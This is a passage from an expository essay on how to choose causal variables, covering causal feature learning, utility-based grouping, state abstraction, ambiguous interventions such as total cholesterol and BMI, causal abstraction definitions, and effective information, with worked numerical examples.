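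The paper's answer is that proportionality always applies within a chosen space of possibilities. If the space includes tickling, the broader variable is more proportional, and the paper's account allows this. Yablo's story, however, assumes that only the colour changes. The broad variable also sounds less odd as an answer to a general question. Blanchard notes that if someone asks why pigeons peck, rather than why this one pecked just now, a list of all the usual causes is a good reply. CFL deals with general relations of this kind, so the complaint about long lists has less force against it.

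In CFL, the researcher determines the space of possibilities by deciding what to record. If the microstates are hues, the causal partition can't include tickling, no matter how often tickling makes pigeons peck.

These replies don't undermine Franklin-Hall's broader conclusion that something other than proportionality has to limit which variables are candidates for the best cause. She describes two ways to set the limit. One is to allow only variables that match natural properties, but she is wary of this because philosophers would probably just copy the list from the sciences. The other is to appeal to human interests or practices. John Campbell, for instance, prefers variables that people can currently manipulate. We can change someone's behaviour by talking to them, but we can't easily do it by setting the states of their neurons, which gives us a reason to explain the behaviour in psychological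 terms. On Campbell's proposal, a new way of controlling neurons could change which variables are candidates, even if the behaviour stayed the same.

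## Should an agent's goals decide which states are grouped together?

A researcher's goals affect causal feature learning (CFL) only through the choice of effect. The probabilities then determine the groups, regardless of how much anyone cares about the differences between them. In *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, David Kinney and David Watson argue that CFL therefore separates states that belong together and merges states that don't. Their alternative, pragmatic causal feature learning (PCFL), groups states by how well they serve a particular agent.

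### Two brands and four ages at death

Kinney and Watson imagine someone deciding whether to smoke, and which brand. The effect is the person's age at death. Their invented probabilities under intervention are:

| Choice | Dies before 50 | 50–69 | 70–89 | 90 or older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marlboro | 0.026 | 0.25 | 0.698 | 0.026 |
| Another brand | 0.024 | 0.25 | 0.702 | 0.024 |
| Not smoking | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.948 | 0.001 |

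CFL requires exact equality, so it puts the two brands in separate cells. Kinney and Watson object that the difference is trivial for many purposes, and that the variable should just distinguish smokers from non-smokers. CFL also merges dying before 50 with dying at 90 or older, because the two are equally likely whatever the person smokes. Kinney and Watson point out that these are very different outcomes for the person.

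Both problems are less serious than they look. With a tolerance of 0.01, CFL would merge the brands but still separate smokers from non-smokers, whose chances of dying between 70 and 89 differ by about 0.25. Merging the two ages at death loses no information about their probabilities. A Marlboro smoker has a 0.052 chance of the merged outcome, and the two ages are equally likely, so each has a chance of 0.026.

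Allowing a tolerance does not determine which differences are small enough to ignore. A difference of 0.002 in the chance of dying before 50 may not matter much to one smoker. Across ten million smokers, it would mean 20,000 more deaths before 50, which would probably matter to a health ministry.

### Grouping options by whether they are best

PCFL therefore adds a utility function u(c, e), a number for how much the agent values having cause value c together with effect value e. Kinney and Watson give their smoker these utilities, and the last column follows from the two tables:

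| Choice | Dies before 50 | 50–69 | 70–89 | 90 or older | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marlboro | −950 | 1100 | 2100 | 2150 | 1772.00 |
| Another brand | −990 | 1050 | 2050 | 2145 | 1729.32 |
| Not smoking | −1000 | 1000 | 2000 | 2050 | 1947.05 |

The expected utility of an option is its average utility, weighted by the probabilities under intervention:

EU(c) = Σₑ u(c, e) · P(e | do(c)).

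For not smoking, this is 0.001 × (−1000) + 0.05 × 1000 + 0.948 × 2000 + 0.001 × 2050 = 1947.05, which is the highest of the three. Kinney and Watson then define two kinds of equivalence:

- Two cause values belong together if both have the highest expected utility or if neither does.
- Two effect values belong together if the agent gives them the same utility under every cause value.

The two brands now share a cell because neither is the best option. The four ages at death stay separate because the agent values each differently.

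This gives the grouping Kinney and Watson wanted, but PCFL would merge the brands however far apart they were, as long as not smoking was better than both. The difference between the brands is not trivial, since Marlboro beats the other brand by 42.68, about a quarter of the 175.05 by which not smoking beats Marlboro. Most of the 42.68 comes from how much the person enjoys each brand. The other brand is slightly safer, and with Marlboro's utilities it would score 1778.00.

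### New options and new preferences

Kinney and Watson do not consider what happens when the options change, but the answer follows from their definitions. If not smoking is no longer an option, Marlboro becomes the best choice and the two brands fall into separate groups, even though their probabilities and utilities have not changed.

Adding an option can also put old options in the same cell. Suppose a fourth choice has an expected utility of 1950, just above that of not smoking. Not smoking then falls into the same "not best" cell as the two brands, even though smoking makes an early death at least 24 times as likely.

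| Situation | Best option | Other cell |
|---|---|---|
| All three options | Not smoking | Both brands |
| Not smoking is unavailable | Marlboro | Another brand |
| A fourth option is worth 1950 | Fourth option | Both brands and not smoking |
| Not smoking is worth 200 less | Marlboro | Another brand and not smoking |

The last row shows a change in preferences. Suppose the person finds quitting unpleasant enough to take 200 off the utility of not smoking at every age. The expected utility of not smoking falls to 1747.05, below Marlboro's but above the other brand's. Someone who had kept only the old variable would know that not smoking used to be best but not which brand to choose now, while someone who had kept the table of probabilities could redo the calculation.

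The cause variable in PCFL has at most two values, "best" and "not best". Two values are enough for choosing, but usually too few for prediction. Setting the variable to "not best" is an ambiguous manipulation, because in the third row it could mean a 0.026 or a 0.001 chance of dying before 50. An insurer pricing a policy for this person would need more detail.

### Learning the groups from data

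Like CFL, PCFL uses observational data to reduce the number of experiments. The algorithm takes a list of observed cause-effect pairs with the agent's utility for each, and works as follows:

1. Predict the utility from the cause state, which gives an estimate of each state's expected utility.
2. Cluster the cause states by these estimates.
3. List the utilities of each effect state across the causes, and cluster effect states with similar lists.

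A researcher can then test one member of each group of causes and merge all the groups that turn out not to be best.

The first step is simpler than in CFL. Kinney and Watson point out that the CFL algorithm compares the average effect of each cause, even though two causes with the same average effect can give the possible effects different probabilities. PCFL's definition requires only the average.

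They also prove a counterpart to the Causal Coarsening Theorem for causes. For almost every joint distribution, if two states have the same expected utility when observed, either both are best when set or neither is. They take "almost every" over all joint distributions, without fixing the partitions as Chalupka's corrected theorem does. In this form the result is true but saves hardly any experiments, because in almost every distribution all states have different expected utilities. Each state is then its own observational group, and the researcher has to test them all. As with CFL, the method saves work only if suitable groups exist in nature. The grouping of effects needs no such theorem, since it depends only on the utilities.

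Kinney and Watson first compared the two algorithms on 10,000 simulated observations. The cause and the effect could each be −2, −1, 1 or 2, and a hidden variable influenced both. CFL merged the causes −1 and 1 because they had the same outcome probabilities. PCFL kept them separate because the agent's expected utility was 4.50 for −1 and 7.50 for 1. The utilities differed because the agent cared about the cause itself as well as the outcome, as a smoker cares about the taste of cigarettes. PCFL instead merged −2 and 2, which each had an expected utility of 2.25. Both algorithms recovered the groups that their definitions imply, so the simulation checks the software but cannot show that either grouping is better.

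The second comparison reused the Pacific wind and temperature maps from the El Niño study. Kinney and Watson invented an agent who strongly prefers sea temperatures near 26°C, with a utility of about 3 at 26.0°C that turns negative by 26.2°C. With four clusters each for wind and temperature, PCFL found only one distinct wind pattern, an extreme version of the westerly winds linked to El Niño. They interpret this result as reflecting the agent's strong aversion to El Niño and relative indifference to other weather.

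The result shows that changing the utilities can change the groups in real data. But nobody used the groups to make a decision, and nobody can set the winds over the Pacific, so "best wind pattern" has no practical meaning here. A fishing fleet's decision about whether to sail would be a better test, because the fleet could choose after seeing the winds.

### Grouping situations instead of options

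In the fishing example, the agent has to group situations in which it might act, not the actions themselves. Researchers in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns which actions earn the most reward, call this state abstraction. In 2006, Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman arranged several rules for it in a hierarchy. From finest to coarsest, two states belong together if they have:

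1. the same reward and the same chances of leading to each group of states, for every action
2. the same long-run value for every action, under every policy (a rule for choosing actions)
3. the same long-run value for every action, provided that the agent acts optimally afterwards
4. the same best action, with the same value
5. the same best action

Any two states that one rule groups together also share a group under the rules below it.

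The household with a kettle shows the difference. Suppose that stomach illness costs 100, a learning difficulty 500 and boiling the water 5. Boiling removes the risk from germs but not from lead, and bottled water contains neither but costs 30. With the probabilities from the water example, the expected costs are:

| Water | Drink from the tap | Boil first | Buy bottled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No germs or lead | 27 | 32 | 57 |
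| Germs only | 65 | 32 | 57 |
| Lead only | 102 | 107 | 57 |
| Germs and lead | 140 | 107 | 57 |

When the household makes only one decision, the first three rules give the same four groups. The last two rules give three, because the household should buy bottled water whenever there is lead, with or without germs. If the shop runs out of bottles, the fourth rule gives four groups, but the fifth gives only two. The fifth rule then puts water with only lead in the same group as clean water, because boiling helps with neither.

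That grouping is enough to act on, but it hides an important difference, so a household that used it would have no reason to look for a lead filter. Li, Walsh and Littman also showed that a standard learning algorithm using the coarsest rule's groups may settle on a worse policy, even though those groups are fine enough to express the best one.

PCFL resembles the fifth rule in keeping only what is best, although it sorts actions instead of states.

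In 2020, Christopher Grimm and colleagues introduced a related idea for whole models of the environment, called value equivalence. Given a set of policies and a set of functions that assign values to states, two models are value equivalent if they always agree on the expected value one step ahead. A model that predicts only what matters for reward may therefore do as well as a complete one. As the sets grow, fewer models are value equivalent to the true environment, until only models that match it remain.

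Suppose that utility depends only on the outcome, and that we group interventions with the same expected utility. A single utility function may give very large groups, but if we require equal expected utility under every possible utility function, we get exactly CFL's causal partition. For example, take a function that is 1 for dying before 50 and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is the probability of dying before 50, so interventions with the same expected utility under this function must give the same probability of dying before 50. The same argument works for every other age. Conversely, interventions that give the same outcome probabilities have the same expected utility under any function. CFL is therefore the right method for someone who knows which outcomes matter but not how much each one matters.

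### How people choose the level of detail

Experiments suggest that people use both kinds of grouping. In *Building compressed causal models of the world*, Kinney and Lombrozo use two measures of what is lost by making a cause variable coarser. The first is how many bits of information about the effect are lost when every intervention on the finer variable is equally likely. The second is how much expected utility is lost by someone who has to make a decision with the coarser variable.

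In the first experiment, 450 people each read about an invented insect, mushroom or rock. In one version, 70 per cent of insect larvae raised in a warm, dry tank developed blue wings, compared with 1 per cent in cold tanks. For warm, humid tanks, the figure was 70, 85 or 98 per cent, depending on the group. Participants rated how good it would be to include various claims in a summary, such as "raising larvae in a warm tank causes blue wings" or the same claim about a warm, humid tank. The other versions used the same percentages, and the results combine all of them:

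| Blue wings in warm, humid tanks | Information lost by ignoring humidity | Participants who preferred the shorter claim |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 bits | 36% |
| 85% | 0.01 bits | 21% |
| 98% | 0.06 bits | 10% |

When the extra detail made no difference, people gave the shorter claim a higher average rating, but only about a third of them strictly preferred it to the more detailed one. The preference for simplicity was therefore modest. A second experiment with 483 people found the same pattern. In a third experiment, Kinney and Lombrozo tested whether people favour the cause that makes the largest difference to the chance of the effect. Ratings depended on how much information was lost, not on the size of that difference.

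The fourth experiment added a decision, with participants imagining that they were either stocking a pharmacy with headache medicines or choosing training programmes for new employees. In one version of the pharmacy task, Type-1 Reptol helped 85 or 98 per cent of patients, Type-2 Reptol helped 70 per cent, and both types of another ingredient, Psylo, helped 1 per cent. Some participants had to stock any medicine that helped at least 50 per cent of patients, and others any that helped at least 80 per cent.

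At a threshold of 50 per cent, a pharmacist needs to know only whether a medicine contains Reptol, but at 80 per cent the type matters too. Suppose the four medicines are equally common, and a correct decision scores 1 and a wrong one 0. At the 80 per cent threshold, someone who knows the type always decides correctly, whereas someone who knows only the ingredient gets half of the Reptol decisions wrong and scores 0.75 on average. Ignoring the type lowers the average score by 0.25 at this threshold but makes no difference at 50 per cent. If Type-1 Reptol helps 85 per cent of patients, ignoring the type loses 0.01 bits of information at either threshold.

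At the lower threshold, Kinney and Lombrozo found no significant difference between the ratings of broad claims, such as "Reptol reduces headaches", and detailed ones, such as "Type-1 Reptol reduces headaches". At the higher threshold, people preferred the detailed claims, and the preference was stronger when ignoring the detail lost more information. The analysis covered 372 people and excluded 408 who failed comprehension checks. The patterns were similar overall when everyone was included. In a fifth experiment, 400 people summarised what they had learned in their own words, and their summaries were again less detailed when the detail did not affect the decision.

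Goals changed which claims people wanted in a summary, but there is no sign that they changed which claims people believed. Kinney and Lombrozo treat both the shorter and the more detailed claims as true, and take the ratings to show which true claims are most apt. They also prove that the two measures of loss are the same for an agent whose only goal is to predict the effect and who scores each prediction by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. By that standard, CFL also serves a goal, which is to predict the chosen effect accurately.

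### Does the goal set the question or the answer?

Kinney and Watson consider the objection that PCFL trivialises the problem. If the analyst has to supply the agent's preferences, the output may just restate them without revealing anything about the system. They reply that scientific discovery is always directed at goals.

Their own smoking example contains a more specific answer. Marlboro has a higher utility than not smoking at every age of death, so someone who saw only the utilities would choose Marlboro. Not smoking is best only because of the probabilities, which no preference can change. The grouping of causes therefore depends on facts about smoking. But the objection succeeds for the grouping of effects, because an analyst could group the ages at death without any data on smoking.

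Many people would say that an agent's goals should determine which effect to explain, but not which states are grouped together once that effect is chosen. Woodward's version of proportionality works this way, because it ranks variables only for a given effect, as *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality* notes.

PCFL is compatible with this view if the utilities and the list of options count as part of the question. "Which of these options is best for this person?" has a factual answer, and two analysts with the same tables would agree on it. But this question is much narrower than "How does smoking affect the age at which people die?" People with other preferences can also use the probabilities that answer the broader question, as can the same person after a change of mind. The answer to the narrower question may change when a new brand becomes available.

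The broader question is the better basis for a variable that many people will use for a long time. The narrower one makes sense when keeping all the detail is impractical, as it might be for a program that has to react to millions of different images. Goals can then determine which differences to drop, though people with different goals will want to drop different ones.

Dropping detail to suit a goal also affects what listeners can infer. Kinney and Lombrozo (2024), in *Tell me your (cognitive) budget, and I'll tell you what you value*, compare two claims about what increases bicycle purchases: living in a neighbourhood with many families with children, and living in an affluent neighbourhood with many such families. Whether a speaker mentions affluence depends partly on the data and partly on what the speaker cares about. Kinney and Lombrozo argue that a listener who knows any two of the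 data, the speaker's values and the level of detail can infer the third. Their four experiments with 1,323 people gave results in line with this. If the speaker leaves out affluence, a listener who knows neither the data nor the speaker's values cannot tell whether affluence makes no difference to bicycle purchases or the speaker had no use for the distinction.

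## How do the available interventions shape the variables?

The chosen effect determines which outcomes a grouping has to predict, but those outcomes also depend on what people do to the system beforehand. Suppose two households draw the same water and worry about the same illness, but only one has a kettle to boil the water. The same water could then make one household ill and not the other, so the two may need different variables to describe it.

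### Grouping relative to a repertoire

Let A be an agent's intervention repertoire, written as a list of operations. An operation starts with the system in some microstate, changes it or leaves it alone, and then lets the effect follow. Relative to A, two microstates i and j belong together if and only if

P(T | a, i) = P(T | a, j) for every operation a in A.

CFL's causal partition is the case with a single operation, which is to leave the system in the microstate that the experimenter has set.

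Each operation gives a partition by itself, and the partition for A is the product of these. Adding operations to a repertoire can therefore split cells but never merge them, and the same is true of adding an effect.

In the water example, let stomach illness be the effect, and suppose people can serve a sample as it is, boil it first or add chlorine. Suppose also that silt shelters germs from chlorine, so that chlorine works only in clear water. The chances of illness are then:

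| Water | Served as it is | Boiled | Chlorinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No germs | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Germs, clear | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Germs, cloudy | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.40 |

Different repertoires give different groups:

| Repertoire | Groups of samples |
|---|---|
| Serve | Germs; no germs |
| Boil | All samples together |
| Serve or boil | Germs; no germs |
| Chlorinate | Germs in cloudy water; all other samples |
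| Serve or chlorinate | No germs; germs in clear water; germs in cloudy water |

If a law makes everyone boil their water, the variable no longer distinguishes water with germs from water without them, because every sample now carries the same risk. If boiling is optional, the variable has to distinguish them again. The compulsory case doesn't contradict the rule about enlarging A, because the law removes the option of serving water unboiled.

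Once chlorine is an available treatment, the variable includes cloudiness, because silt determines whether chlorine works. The effect is still stomach illness, and silt still makes no difference to anyone who drinks the water untreated.

Some operations never split a cell. For example, pouring the sample away and opening a bottle gives the same result whatever was in the sample, so making this operation available doesn't create any new distinctions between samples.

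### What the operations can reveal

The definition takes the probabilities as known. A learner has to find them with the same operations, and some repertoires make this impossible. Imagine a household whose tap water always contains both germs and silt and whose only tool is a filter that removes both. Its members fall ill less often when they use the filter. Two explanations fit equally well:

| Water | Risk if germs cause the illness | Risk if silt causes it |
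|---|---|---|
| Germs and silt (unfiltered) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Neither (filtered) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Germs only | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Silt only | 0.02 | 0.40 |

The household only drinks the first two kinds of water, for which the explanations predict the same effects, so more data from the filter wouldn't show which explanation is right. A kettle would, because boiling kills the germs and leaves the silt. Until the household has a kettle, "filtered or unfiltered" is a good variable for it, since each value has a single effect. Once it does, "unfiltered" covers both boiled and unboiled water and no longer has a single effect.

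Data also give a poor idea of what an operation could achieve if nobody has performed it yet. *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* (Zoh, Yu and colleagues, 2023) makes this point about a common measure of a factor's importance, the share of the variation in an outcome that it explains. A drug that nobody has developed explains none of the variation. Variants of the insulin gene explain very little of the variation in diabetes across the population, but insulin is central to treating the disease. When the variables themselves are hidden, whether anyone can recover them also depends on the range of interventions in the data.

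### When total cholesterol works as a cause

The standard example of an ambiguous manipulation comes from Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. They imagine researchers who find that people with high cholesterol have more heart disease and who recommend diets to lower it. Unknown to the researchers, there are two kinds of cholesterol: LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. In the simplest version each can be low or high:

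| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

Setting total cholesterol to "medium" results in a risk of either 0.1 or 0.8. With the frequencies that Spirtes and Scheines assume for HDL and LDL, the risk in the whole population is about 0.48, so the same instruction could help patients or harm them.

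They consider several ways to report the effect of "medium" total cholesterol. A careful analyst could report both risks, average them using prior beliefs about how people will carry out the manipulation, or say "can't tell". A single number such as 0.1 with no warning would be misleading, and this is what a randomised trial of total cholesterol would give. Randomisation removes confounding, but the trial's data would not show that another drug with the same effect on the total could lead to a risk of 0.8.

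An algorithm that allows for ambiguous manipulations can draw fewer conclusions. Suppose researchers measure total cholesterol, heart disease and two other diseases, one caused by HDL and the other by LDL. They can ask twelve questions of the form "does changing this variable affect that one?" An algorithm that assumes all manipulations are unambiguous returns "no effect" for six of them and "can't tell" for the rest. One of the six "no effect" results is that changing total cholesterol doesn't affect the disease caused by HDL. This is wrong, because raising the total through HDL raises the risk of that disease from 0.2 to 0.9. Without the assumption, only two "no effect" results remain.

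Whether total cholesterol is good enough in practice depends on how people can change it. Suppose that HDL and LDL vary continuously, in some convenient unit, and that

risk = 0.10 + 0.04 × LDL − 0.04 × HDL.

Suppose also that every available diet keeps LDL at three times HDL. A total of T then consists of 0.75T of LDL and 0.25T of HDL, so

risk = 0.10 + 0.04 × 0.75T − 0.04 × 0.25T = 0.10 + 0.02T.

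As long as diets are the only intervention, the total works as a cause. Each extra unit raises the risk by 0.02, whichever diet produced it. Now a company develops a drug that raises HDL and leaves LDL alone:

| Treatment | LDL | HDL | Total | LDL minus HDL | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting diet | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0.18 |
| Richer diet | 3.75 | 1.25 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.20 |
| Starting diet plus drug | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0.14 |

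The richer diet and the drug both raise the total from 4 to 5, but the diet raises the risk and the drug lowers it. A trial of diets would have estimated the figure of 0.02 correctly, but using that figure to predict the drug's effect would have given the wrong direction.

Varying the diets alone could not have shown this, because every diet produces a combination in which the difference between LDL and HDL is exactly half the total. Under the diets, the total and the difference are therefore the same variable on two scales. The drug changes the ratio between them, so a doctor who can prescribe it needs to look at the difference.

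Dong points out that adjusting for other variables can't remove this problem, even though it looks like confounding. For example, changing total cholesterol while holding HDL fixed just means changing LDL. Researchers need to choose different variables unless they can keep to a narrower set of cases. In Dong's biodiversity example, more diverse ecosystems tend to be more stable, but two habitats with the same diversity may differ in stability because their species interact differently. Diversity may still be a well-defined cause of stability among ecosystems whose species interact in similar ways, much as total cholesterol is among diets that keep the same ratio of HDL to LDL.

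Whether an intervention is ambiguous also depends on the effect being studied. Spirtes and Scheines change their example so that the risk of heart disease is 0.1, 0.3 or 0.8 for low, medium and high total cholesterol, regardless of which kind makes up the total. Setting the total to "medium" then has a determinate effect on heart disease. Its effect on the disease caused by HDL is still ambiguous, because the risk could be 0.2 or 0.9. Dong concludes that an intervention is well-defined only relative to an effect of interest. Total cholesterol could be a bad variable for studying heart disease and still be a good one for studying something else.

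The revised example requires high HDL alone and high LDL alone to carry exactly the same risk, 0.3. Methods that infer causes from data usually assume that such coincidences don't happen, so Spirtes and Scheines have to relax this assumption to allow the example. CFL makes a similar concession by assuming that nature contains macro-variables.

### Does obesity have an effect of its own?

Epidemiologists have long debated ambiguous manipulation in the case of obesity. In *Does obesity shorten life?*, Hernán and Taubman (2008) examined studies that compare the death rates of people with different body mass indexes (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres). They argued that these studies never specify which ways of changing BMI they are comparing, and that different ways of reaching the same BMI may lead to different death rates.

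The studies would then violate consistency, the condition that people who happen to have a certain BMI fare as they would have fared if someone had given them that BMI. *Does water kill?* (Hernán, 2016) treats consistency as one of the conditions for interpreting a number as a causal effect. Hernán and Taubman suggest that researchers who want to inform policy should study habits that people can change, such as diet and exercise.

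One objection is that this excludes too much. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* points out that high blood pressure, high cholesterol and inherited BRCA mutations are also states, so they would no longer count as causes either. Epidemiologists would then study only interventions and give up the search for the causes of disease, a search that has served them well.

Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, rejects the premise that the available interventions shape the variables. On his account, do(obesity = x) refers to a hypothetical minimal change that establishes the state x and changes nothing else, including the bodily processes that respond to x. How to bring that state about in practice is a separate question. Anyone interested in the means can define another operator for them, or calculate the effects of diet and exercise directly.

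Pearl compares obesity with air pressure. Nobody can change the pressure in a tyre without changing the volume, temperature or amount of gas, and each of these changes may have side effects. People still talk sensibly about the effect of tyre pressure on how bumpy a ride is.

Pearl (2019) also explains, in *On the Interpretation of do(x)*, why such quantities are useful. Governments can't directly stop people from smoking, but they can restrict cigarette advertising. The effect of advertising on cancer depends on how easily a particular population is swayed, whereas the effect of smoking is a biological fact that researchers can carry over from one country to another. If smoking had no effect on cancer, they could conclude that cigarette taxes would not reduce cancer. Pearl argues that claims about ideal interventions, such as directly stopping people from smoking, are testable because they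 have consequences for interventions that people can perform.

Pearl concedes that BMI is only a coarse proxy and that a description of obesity should ideally list many factors. Once the full list is fixed, do(obesity = x) leaves nothing unspecified that could affect the outcome. But BMI counts muscle and fat alike, so do(BMI = 25) doesn't specify how much of each a person has, just as a total cholesterol of 5 doesn't specify how much of it is LDL. Pearl's defence therefore works for a detailed bodily state, but much less well for the BMI values that the studies recorded.

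Dong separates two reasons why diet and exercise might lead to different death rates at the same BMI:

- The two programmes leave people in different bodily states that happen to share a BMI. Then BMI is a faulty variable.
- The two programmes leave people in the same bodily state, but exercise also helps in some other way. Then the variable is fine and the intervention has a side effect.

Suppose a group's ten-year risk of death is 0.10, and a diet lowers it to 0.08 while an exercise programme with the same weight loss lowers it to 0.06. If exercise without weight loss lowered the risk by 0.02 in a further trial, weight loss would account for a reduction of 0.02 in both programmes, provided the benefits of exercise and weight loss add up. If exercise without weight loss didn't lower the risk, the more likely explanation would be that the two programmes changed people's bodies differently.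 Dong notes that Hernán and Taubman offer no evidence that the effect of obesity itself is inconsistent, so their argument doesn't show that obesity is the wrong variable.

Much of this dispute is about whose interventions count. Hernán and Taubman consider a health department, which can promote diets or exercise but cannot set anyone's BMI. Pearl imagines an experiment by "Lady Nature", who can change the fat content of a single muscle and nothing else. The health department needs variables that match its programmes, while a physiologist needs variables that match what the body responds to. Dong adds that the health department has a practical reason to keep obesity as a variable as well, because obesity is easier to monitor across a country than people's habits.

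### Causal abstraction for a stated set of interventions

Total cholesterol is a faithful summary under diets and an unfaithful one once the drug exists. The theory of causal abstraction makes this precise by writing the allowed interventions into the definition of a coarse model. Paul Rubenstein and colleagues proposed the definition in 2017, and Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, restate it. It has five ingredients:

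- a detailed causal model L
- a coarse causal model H
- a map τ that takes each detailed state to a coarse one
- a set I of allowed interventions on the detailed model
- a map ω that translates each allowed intervention into an intervention on the coarse model

H is an exact transformation of L if, for every intervention ι in I,

τ(P_L after ι) = P_H after ω(ι).

An analyst can predict what an intervention will do by carrying it out in the detailed model and then coarsening the result, or by translating the intervention first and carrying it out in the coarse model. The definition requires that both methods give the same probabilities. The translation must also preserve order, so that if one intervention fixes everything another does and more, the same holds for their translations.

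In the cholesterol example, τ adds up LDL and HDL, and the coarse model has the rule risk = 0.10 + 0.02T. If the intervention set I contains only the diets, the detailed and coarse models always give the same risk. If I also contains the drug, the detailed model gives a total of 5 and a risk of 0.14 under the drug, while the coarse model gives a risk of 0.20 for the same total. The coarse model is therefore an abstraction of the detailed model when I contains only the diets, but not when it also contains the drug.

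The requirement becomes trivial if the set of interventions I is small enough. If I contains only the option of doing nothing, any coarse model that reproduces the observed probabilities qualifies, even one in which the barometer causes the storm. So a claim that one model is an abstraction of another means little unless it specifies the interventions.

The definition can also hold under some background conditions and fail under others. Suppose that diets preserve the ratio of LDL to HDL a person was born with, and that this ratio is 3 in one population and 2 in another. In the second population, a total of T is two thirds LDL and one third HDL, so the risk is 0.10 + 0.04 × T/3. At a total of 3, the risk is 0.14, but the model from the first population predicts 0.16. Rubenstein's definition holds the background conditions fixed. In 2019, Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern proposed a stricter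 definition that requires the two routes to agree for every probability distribution over the background causes. They also defined a strong form of abstraction, in which the coarse model has to be right about every intervention on its own variables.

Felekis and colleagues define an abstraction relative to a set of interventions and a set of background distributions that might plausibly occur. This is a compromise, since nobody can collect data under every possible distribution, and data from a single one may not carry over to others. Their method starts from data gathered under one set of background conditions and looks for the map τ with the smallest worst-case error over all distributions within a distance, chosen by the researcher, of the distribution of those data. They report that it does better than earlier methods when conditions shift. A larger distance protects against larger shifts,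 but the resulting map may fit the original conditions less closely.

Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, note that most existing definitions of causal abstraction rule out conflicting interventions, because they let two detailed values share a coarse value only if both have the same downstream effects. They point out that this condition is hard to check and that common ways of compressing data are likely to violate it.

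Their alternative interprets a coarse intervention as a random choice among the detailed ones that it covers. In their example, insurance plans 1 and 2 are cheap and plan 3 is expensive. Insurers approve 90 per cent of claims under plans 1 and 3 but only 10 per cent under plan 2. The effect of "choosing a cheap plan" is therefore ambiguous. There are two insurance companies. Among the cheap plans that the first company sells, 80 per cent are plan 1, and among those of the second, only 20 per cent are. Using these proportions as weights, a cheap plan leads to approval with the following probabilities:

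- from the first company: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74
- from the second company: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

In the detailed model, the company matters only through the plan that a customer gets. In the coarse model it also matters among people who all have cheap plans, so the coarse model needs an extra arrow from company to approval. Xia and Bareinboim give general rules for adding such arrows and prove that the resulting diagram captures every constraint on the coarse variables. (Their overall figure of 0.596 for cheap plans assumes that the first company has 70 per cent of the customers. The model they describe splits customers evenly, which would give 0.50.)

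The coarse model is consistent, but its numbers depend on how companies currently sell plans. If a regulator banned plan 1, the chance of approval with a cheap plan would fall to 0.10 at both companies. The weights suit an analyst who wants to know what happens to people who pick a cheap plan in the current market, but they are a poor choice if the market may change.

Several of these definitions share one equation. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) treat each question about a model, such as the effect of an intervention, as a query. They show that many existing notions of abstraction require that translating the input with τ and then applying the coarse query gives the same result as applying the detailed query and then translating the output. The notions differ in which queries they cover and in how they pair detailed queries with coarse ones.

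When the queries are specific interventions, the map from detailed to coarse interventions is partial, so some detailed interventions have no coarse counterpart and the equation imposes no condition on them. An analyst could therefore keep total cholesterol as a valid abstraction after the drug arrives by leaving the drug out of the map, but the coarse model would then not cover a treatment that doctors use. Researchers who interpret neural networks with causal abstraction face the same choice about which interventions to include, on a larger scale, because they can set any part of the network to any value.

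### Effective information and the weight of each intervention

The definitions so far depend on which interventions are possible. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel's theory of causal emergence also requires choosing how often to perform each one. Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi introduced the theory in 2013 and argued that a coarse description of a system can contain stronger causal relations than the underlying detailed description.

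Their measure is called effective information. An experimenter sets the system to each of its n states equally often and records the next state. Effective information is the average number of bits that the intervention reveals about what happens next:

EI = (1/n) Σₓ D[P(next state | do(x)) ‖ average of these distributions over all x],

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

Take a system with eight states. From any of the first seven, it moves to one of those seven at random, with a probability of 1/7 each. From the eighth it always stays where it is. If the experimenter sets all eight states equally often, each state also comes next with an average probability of 1/8. The contributions are:

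- for each of the seven: log₂[(1/7) / (1/8)] = log₂(8/7) ≈ 0.19 bits
- for the eighth: log₂[1 / (1/8)] = 3 bits

The average is (7 × 0.19 + 3) / 8 ≈ 0.54 bits. Grouping the first seven states into one coarse state gives a system with two states, each of which always leads to itself. Setting each of these states half of the time gives log₂[1 / (1/2)] = 1 bit. On Hoel's interpretation, the coarse level has causal emergence because its effective information is higher than that of the detailed level.

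The difference comes entirely from the frequencies. In this system, all that an intervention can tell anyone about the next state is whether it will be the eighth. An experimenter who treats eight states equally chooses the eighth one time in eight, and one who treats two groups equally chooses it half of the time. The second experimenter learns more because the answer is less predictable in advance. The same experiment works at the detailed level:

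| Level | How often the experimenter sets each state | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | Each of the eight: 1/8 | 0.54 |
| Coarse | Each of the two groups: 1/2 | 1 |
| Detailed | The eighth: 1/2; each of the others: 1/14 | 1 |

In the last row, each of the seven states contributes log₂[(1/7) / (1/14)] = 1 bit, and so does the eighth.

In general, if an experimenter sets a coarse state by choosing among its microstates with fixed weights, the coarse state is a function of the microstate. Summarising both the cause and the effect can't create information about how they are related. So if each microstate is set with the same frequency at both levels, the detailed level always has at least as many bits as the coarse one.

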